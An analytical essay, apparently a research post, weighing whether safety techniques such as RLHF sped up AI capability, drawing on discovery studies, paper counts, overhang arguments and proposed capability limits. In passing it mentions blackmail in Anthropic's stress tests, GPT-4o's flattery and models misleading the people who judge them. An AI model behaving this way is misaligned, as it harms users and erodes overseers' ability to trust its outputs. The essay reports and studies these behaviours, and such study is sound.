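Suppose capability and safety could be measured in the same unit, and a technique produces 80 units of capability benefit and 20 units of safety benefit for each year of use. A competitor would have found the capability part three months later, so the inventors added 80 × 0.25 = 20 units of capability. Nobody else would have adapted the technique for safety for another two years, so they added 20 × 2 = 40 units of safety. Safety is therefore two-thirds of what the inventors added, even though it is only one-fifth of the technique's effect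 on a model. If the two delays were swapped, the inventors would have added 160 units of capability and 5 of safety.

RLHF may be partly like the first case. Companies had an obvious reason to collect comparisons of helpfulness, and less reason to pay people to provoke dangerous answers. But offensive chatbots are also bad for business, so the safety part might have followed soon after.

A short head start can matter. *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a LessWrong discussion, begins from the view that a discovery has little impact if somebody else would soon have made it. One reply points out that if important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. RLHF could have brought reasoning models forward in this way, though the lead would shrink if chips or money limited progress instead. Christiano's and Habryka's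 estimates for ChatGPT differ in large part because they disagree about such knock-on effects.

### Evidence from independent discovery

The best evidence that a technique would have been developed anyway is that separate groups found it at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, he argued that discoveries with a single author were "merely forestalled multiples", which other people would have made if someone hadn't made them first.

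Merton had 264 cases of multiple discovery, and a later researcher took ten years to collect 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citations to search for cases on a much larger scale. A paper displaces an older one if later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the old one. They counted a multiple discovery when several papers displaced the same predecessor, and found enough cases to conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

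This is weak evidence about AI techniques. Their main dataset excluded conference papers, where a lot of AI research appears, and two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent. Citation methods can easily mistake related papers for independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a different citation method to pick out 80 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries, and found on checking that only 34 were independent. Another 30 came from authors who had spread their own findings over several papers. Even an inevitable breakthrough could still have come earlier or later, and Li and colleagues accept that funding and collaboration affect when breakthroughs happen.

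*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It started with 483,809 pairs of papers that later researchers had used in similar ways. Filtering left 162 candidate pairs. Only four of these were on the same topic, and the final check confirmed one as a simultaneous discovery.

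AI researchers may duplicate each other's work more often than that implies. They post papers online as soon as they finish them, and *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* suggests that this turns parallel discoveries into chains of citations. A group that was a month from the same result sees the paper, cites it and moves on to something else. The record then shows one inventor and one follower, but not how close the second group was.

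*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) gives evidence for the opposite view. It lists 14 features of neural networks that different groups invented at least three times. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, had five separate origins, or four under a stricter definition. However, a list of repeated inventions can't show how many features were invented only once.

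The histories of the five techniques are more useful than these statistics. People had used best-of-N selection before OpenAI's experiments with critiques, so the general approach didn't depend on safety researchers. With RLHF, the early language-model teams shared so many staff and former colleagues that their agreement is weak evidence of what unconnected teams would have done.

### Commercial incentives and delays

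Incentives are a second clue, because companies are likely to develop anything that makes their products better. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 of them (39%) under "enhancing human feedback", which includes RLHF, constitutional methods and debate, and 19 under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They found no papers on controlling models that developers can't trust, or on risks from several AI systems interacting.

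Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. RLHF does all three, and helps most by making products more useful. Debate does none of these yet, because it isn't ready for use in products. They therefore expected companies to concentrate on the methods closest to working.

On this evidence, somebody would probably have developed RLHF and AI feedback fairly soon anyway. Safety researchers would have made more of a difference by working on methods that companies had little reason to develop, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

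But an incentive that was obvious in 2024 may not have been in 2017. Most researchers Christiano spoke to before then thought RLHF impractical, and Hassabis later expected it to fail. Companies don't develop a technique for profit unless they expect it to be profitable, so the incentives analysis is better evidence about later improvements to RLHF than about its invention.

The delay between a technique's invention and its adoption is harder to interpret. Nearly five years passed between RLHF's use on simulated robots and InstructGPT. If other developers could have benefited from RLHF throughout that time but ignored it, its inventors probably made it arrive much earlier. If everyone had to wait for larger models, as Amodei's comment that the smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF suggests, starting early made much less difference.

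Long neglect doesn't prove that a discovery mattered either. Another reply in the LessWrong discussion cites Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance went unnoticed for decades until several scientists rediscovered them. Mendel was clearly far ahead of everyone else, but genetics might have developed at much the same time without him.

### What counts of safety papers can show

Later counts cover more papers but classify them differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Of these 1,178, 383 had authors at the companies. The companies' work increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and classified 398 of them (18.2%) as alignment training.

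The 39% at three companies is about twice the 18.2% in the wider literature. Commercial incentives could explain the gap, but so could the use of different categories, since "enhancing human feedback" and "alignment training" don't cover the same work.

None of these counts measures how later capability research used safety papers. Citation totals are a fragile substitute because one missing paper can change them substantially. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appears to omit the InstructGPT paper, which matters most to an argument about RLHF and had about 13,000 citations. They counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, so including that paper would have raised the total by nearly three-quarters.

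A proper study would work out what each paper that cites a safety technique used it for. But many authors cite earlier work only as background, and others use an idea without citing its source. DeepSeek, for example, did not cite OpenAI's work on critique models, which could mean that it worked independently or just omitted the citation.

### Harm that leaves no trace

Researchers can measure a ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark in an afternoon, but prevented harm is much harder to measure. Suppose safety training cuts the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous help from two in a million conversations to one. A test with 1,000 ordinary conversations would almost certainly find no cases before or after the training. Over 100 million conversations a week, the training would prevent 100 cases, but nobody could identify them.

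It is even harder to establish whether a technique reduced the risk of catastrophe. If it cut the chance of one from 2% a year to 1%, the most likely outcome in any given year would be no catastrophe either way.

Researchers do run artificial tests that provoke bad behaviour much more often than ordinary use does, as Anthropic did with blackmail. These tests can show that a technique changes a model, but not how much harm it prevents in ordinary use. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on systems in use and about 1% studied people.

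This makes the safety benefits look smaller than they are, especially for rare and serious harms. Developers can also overstate the benefits by crediting their safeguards with preventing a disaster that was never likely. Some of the benchmarks they report mostly track capability, so an ordinary capability gain can look like a safety gain.

Harms that a technique causes can also go unrecorded. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of only six company papers on how models influence people's behaviour, including through flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction. Companies have the conversation logs that would show such problems, but publishing them could lead to lawsuits. This probably makes RLHF's net effect on safety look better than it was. GPT-4o's flattery became widely known because one update made it hard to miss, but a milder version might have gone unmeasured for years.

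### Unpublished work and chosen labels

Much of what companies use never appears in a paper. Delaney and colleagues explain that research can make a system both safer and more capable, and that publishing it would help competitors. Companies therefore have the most reason to withhold oversight techniques that also improve their products, so the published record understates how much oversight techniques contribute to capability.

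Process supervision is the clearest example among the five, because OpenAI hasn't explained how its step labels contributed to o1. If the labels were important, process supervision improved reasoning models more than the public evidence suggests.

Secrecy also hides some safety gains. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to withhold some research on resisting attacks, because attackers could learn from it. The public record therefore probably understates the capability gains from process supervision and the safety gains from defences against jailbreaks.

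Secrecy also seems to be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a drop from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models. Outsiders may therefore know less about how companies use these techniques now than they did about InstructGPT.

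Even in published work, the authors choose the label. Saunders's group presented models that criticise answers as a way to help human supervisors, while Zhang's group presented models that write out checks of answers as a way to improve reasoning. The methods are similar, but a count based on these stated purposes would put the first under safety and the second under capability.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 papers, excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. The original self-consistency paper would fail that test, even though later methods for detecting false answers build on it. Delaney and colleagues mostly judged papers by their titles and abstracts, and they say there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

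A reputation for safety helps companies attract staff and customers, so they have a reason to use the safety label generously. WebGPT, for example, was partly an alignment project and partly an attempt to build a more useful language model. Generous labelling makes the safety effort look larger than it was. It also makes safety research look more responsible for capability progress, because the label covers projects that a company would have funded for its products anyway. Capability research that later proves useful for oversight doesn't get the label, so safety looks less dependent on capability research than it is.

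### What would narrow the uncertainty

The most useful experiments would train a separate model for each combination of ingredients. In the chatbot example, these would be a small and a large model, each with and without RLHF. Testing all five techniques in every combination would take 2⁵ = 32 versions of a model, which is affordable with small open models but not with the largest ones. Researchers would need to repeat at least some comparisons at several sizes, since RLHF's effect on Anthropic's models depended on their size. They would also need to test each version for capability and for specific unsafe behaviours.

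The alternatives would also need a fair test, which supervised fine-tuning didn't get in OpenAI's early comparisons. A better test would spend as many hours on writing excellent dialogues as on comparing answers. Developers could now run it at modest cost on a model as capable as GPT-3.5, using only text from before ChatGPT, and have people compare the two chatbots blind. That would largely settle whether Christiano was right about the models, but not whether he was right about how the public and investors would have reacted in 2022.

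To help establish timing, companies could publish dated records of when they started using a technique, what else they tried and why they adopted it. Secrecy would even be useful, because if one company uses a method privately and another invents it 14 months later without any contact, the gap is a direct estimate of how much later the method would have arrived without the first company. Companies could release the dates once the method no longer gave them an advantage. Staff who move between companies would still make some gaps look too short.

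Measuring prevented harm requires data from real use. Companies often release changes to some users before others, and could compare confirmed cases of harm between the two groups in the meantime. If they chose the groups at random, the comparison would work like a medical trial. Measuring rare harms would take a very large number of conversations, which the biggest companies have.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to privacy-protected logs, records of how systems operate, and a list of each model's version and training methods. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would probably need legal protection before they agreed, since the logs could reveal faults they were liable for. The list of training methods would be the easiest part to release, and it alone would show which techniques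 companies still use after they stop publishing papers about them.

These measures would help least in settling the dispute about investment. Researchers can vary how a model is trained and compare the results, but they can't observe how much money would have gone into AI if ChatGPT hadn't launched.

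## Whether a capability gain should count against a safety technique

Suppose researchers could measure a technique's effects on capability and safety in the same unit, and found that 80% of the total was capability and 20% was safety. The technique would have done good overall if each unit of capability did less than a quarter as much harm as a unit of safety did good. People who work on AI safety disagree widely about how much harm capability gains do. Some expect earlier capability to be dangerous in itself, while others think it does little harm or even helps.

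### Choosing work with little spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika think humanity will eventually need capability, and they don't treat it as bad in itself. But because its effect on safety is mixed, they advise safety researchers who want a clear benefit to leave it to others. Many people already work on capability, so safety researchers would contribute more on problems the rest of the field neglects.

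One objection is that some dangers appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers need to help build those models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require stronger models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce them and then study them. Another objection is that a well-meaning group should race ahead and build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any group could reliably keep a large lead, and think the same resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

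Avoiding spillover can also set back safety work. In a 2023 debate about Christiano's defence of RLHF, one commenter guessed that the harm from capability spillover was about 1% of the value of safety work. The commenter thought that avoiding 30% of safety topics would lose at least two to four times as much value as an even cut across all of them, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. These are rough guesses, and even if the average harm is low, a few projects could have much larger effects, as Habryka believes RLHF did.

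Scalable oversight is a harder case. Ren and colleagues describe two opposing intuitive arguments about it and consider both unreliable. One is that it is "late-stage capabilities" work, because once models outperform the people who rate them, developers will need better-than-human feedback to keep improving them, whether or not they care about safety. The other is that nobody can supervise superhuman systems without such methods.

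Both arguments could be right. If developers need a method to make progress, they will probably develop it themselves, so safety researchers who work on it add little capability. The researchers may still influence which version developers adopt. For example, a developer interested only in scores would have no reason to choose the weak verifier that kept solutions readable in Kirchner's experiments.

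### Nielsen's case against alignment work

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that methods like RLHF make AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into terrible behaviour.

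*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) adds that alignment doesn't address the main danger of artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Deep understanding of the world gives people more power both to help and to destroy. For example, quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern materials, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. This concern comes from Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis.

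One company's model may refuse to help with such a search, but armies, criminals or less careful companies can build models that will help, or remove the safeguards from existing ones. Nielsen cites a study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic viruses. This evidence applies most directly to models whose weights anyone can download.

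*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares the problem to fire, which people prevent through wider precautions rather than by making safe matches. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building to the fire code and fire detection. Nielsen wants more work on similar defences against new technologies, and on institutions that can govern those technologies. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies already pay for it, and thinks one more researcher would usually do more good working on defences or governance.

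Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single AI system ends up in control of the world, everything depends on whether that system is aligned. Nielsen agrees that alignment would matter in that case, but still expects the market to supply it. He also thinks alignment work has probably made it less likely that one system takes control, but has brought that possibility closer.

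In 2023, Nielsen was torn over whether people should do this work. By 2025, he believed that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

But his point about the market weakens that charge. If companies would hire someone else to do the same alignment work, a researcher who takes the job hardly speeds up superintelligence. The researcher could do more good elsewhere, but isn't doing much harm. The charge is stronger against early work such as RLHF in 2017, when most researchers thought the method impractical. But the market wasn't supplying the safety benefits then either.

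Nielsen's conclusion also depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities become cheap. He accepts that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, but expects cheaper ones to follow. If they take many years to arrive, a few well-aligned systems could help people build the defences he wants. If they arrive within months, alignment will have brought the danger closer and left little time to prepare.

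### Safer methods that also perform better

In 2024, supporters of negative alignment taxes drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same commercial pressure. They argued that companies will build more capable AI regardless, so researchers should look for safe methods that companies would adopt for their performance alone. Their ideal technique would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve performance so much that no competitor could do without it. They cited RLHF as an early, imperfect example.

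Hendrycks and Mazeika partly agree, since they also want to make safety features easier to adopt so that developers include more of them. But they would be wary of a method that appeals mainly because it greatly improves general capability.

A commenter objected that companies can often use the same method without its safety part. One example was an AI agent that predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent completes 60% of its tasks without this step and 70% when it checks whether each action will work. If it also checks whether the action is ethical, it takes a little longer and completes 69%. This safer agent has a negative alignment tax relative to the original, because it completes nine percentage points more of its tasks. But it completes one point less than the agent that checks only for effectiveness, which a competitor can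 choose instead.

RLHF has the same weakness, because a developer can keep the commercially useful part of the method and drop the safety part. When Anthropic trained a model only for helpfulness, the model was easier to misuse. Developers will keep the safety part only if they, their customers or regulators want it.

The supporters replied that safety and capability might be harder to split in some methods. They hoped to build agents whose goals include other people's interests, so that the same mechanism would make an agent both good at cooperating and unwilling to harm anyone. Another commenter argued that an agent with a second goal would pursue its first less effectively. The supporters answered that other people's welfare could be made part of the agent's own goal. They had not shown that this works in a powerful system, and a developer might still find a way to train an agent that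 understands people without caring about them.

DeepSeek's proof-writing model may be a more practical example. Its training rewarded it for admitting faults in its own proofs, and a model has to find a fault before it can fix it. A developer who removed that reward would probably lose some performance.

A negative alignment tax on today's products also doesn't mean that safe superintelligence will be easier to build than dangerous superintelligence. One critic argued that RLHF makes things worse because it covers up visible failures and leaves the hidden ones, so people think they have made progress. Christiano had already answered a similar objection. He expected that developers without RLHF would cover up visible failures with other quick fixes, and he thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of deeper failures, such as models misleading the people who judge them.

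### Overhangs and the value of later years

A capability overhang is a gap between what existing models could do and what people have so far got them to do. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would widen this gap. People would underestimate AI for longer, then discover its abilities and rush to invest, which would make later progress more abrupt. He thought slowing the growth of training runs would have a similar effect. He would much rather that AI capable of transforming society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending that starts lower has more room to rise suddenly.

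He also argued that safety research becomes more valuable as models get closer to being dangerous, because researchers can study the real problems. A simple calculation combines the two claims. Suppose faster progress now removes one year from the current period, but lengthens the later, more dangerous period by f years. If a later year is worth v times as much to safety research as a current one, the net gain in current years is

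f × v − 1.

Christiano thought f could plausibly be 0.5, meaning that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, since investment, chips, training people and building products would still take time. If later years are as valuable to safety research as current ones, it loses the equivalent of half a current year. If they are twice as valuable, the gain and loss cancel out, and if they are four times as valuable, it gains the equivalent of one current year.

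So the answer can change over time. As dangerous systems get closer, current years become more like the later ones and v falls towards 1. Christiano wrote in 2023 that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 in 2020 and harmful since. That view could justify his early work on RLHF without justifying similar work now.

Some evidence suggests that v was high before 2020. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety researchers then had nothing resembling general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments, much of which turned out to be of little use. Christiano's plans for debate also had to wait for much larger models than he expected. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer anomaly detection as a counterexample, since researchers started on it early and developed better methods than would otherwise exist.

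The value of f is also disputed. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a response to Christiano, the AI safety company Conjecture argued that closing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities. It also claimed that, because progress is exponential, a small advance now could bring catastrophe significantly closer.

The second claim doesn't follow from exponential growth, as commenters pointed out. If capability doubles every d years, a one-off improvement by a factor of g brings every later milestone forward by

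d × log₂ g.

If capability doubles every year, a 5% improvement brings a milestone forward by about 26 days, whether it is two years away or twenty. The head start grows only if the improvement also raises the growth rate. Conjecture's stronger argument was that many small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher excused their own.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, doubts that AI would catch up quickly after a pause in large training runs. A pause would also reduce spending on chips, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Both would take time to recover, so much of the delay would last. But the essay concedes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if only one input to progress had been held back.

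Withholding RLHF could have created an overhang, because companies would have kept buying chips and training larger models, and could have added RLHF later in a few months with little extra computation. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for RLHF than for a general pause, provided that RLHF had little effect on investment. If Habryka is right that RLHF set off much of the investment boom, withholding it would also have slowed chip purchases and the training of larger models, and the overhang would have been smaller.

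Even if capabilities catch up completely after a pause, the pause could be better or worse than steady progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of none followed by a jump to the same point. The answer depends on whether governments and developers would use the steady years to adapt and on how much researchers learn from stronger models.

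### Limits on capability itself

Making products less useful is a roundabout way to slow AI down. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats "capability restraint" as a separate part of developing AI safely, alongside progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risks. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the views are his own. If companies or governments can restrain capability directly, safety researchers have less reason to avoid a useful method because it might speed up AI development.

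OpenAI proposed such limits in late 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants competing companies to agree on a ceiling based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), companies would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

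*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". This is close to Nielsen's view that alignment isn't enough, although he worries at least as much about what people would do with the AI. Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment methods grows.

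Under those rules, safety work would speed up capability by design. A better monitoring method that did nothing for a model's performance could still let companies move to the next level, so a method with no spillover on Hendrycks and Mazeika's tests could bring powerful AI sooner. But companies would first have to show that their safeguards worked, which nobody had to do before using RLHF to build a more popular chatbot.

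Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief notes that the gap opened after pretraining. A perplexity limit would therefore not count capability gains from RLHF, critics or rubrics, and companies that had reached it would have a stronger reason to use these methods to increase capability.
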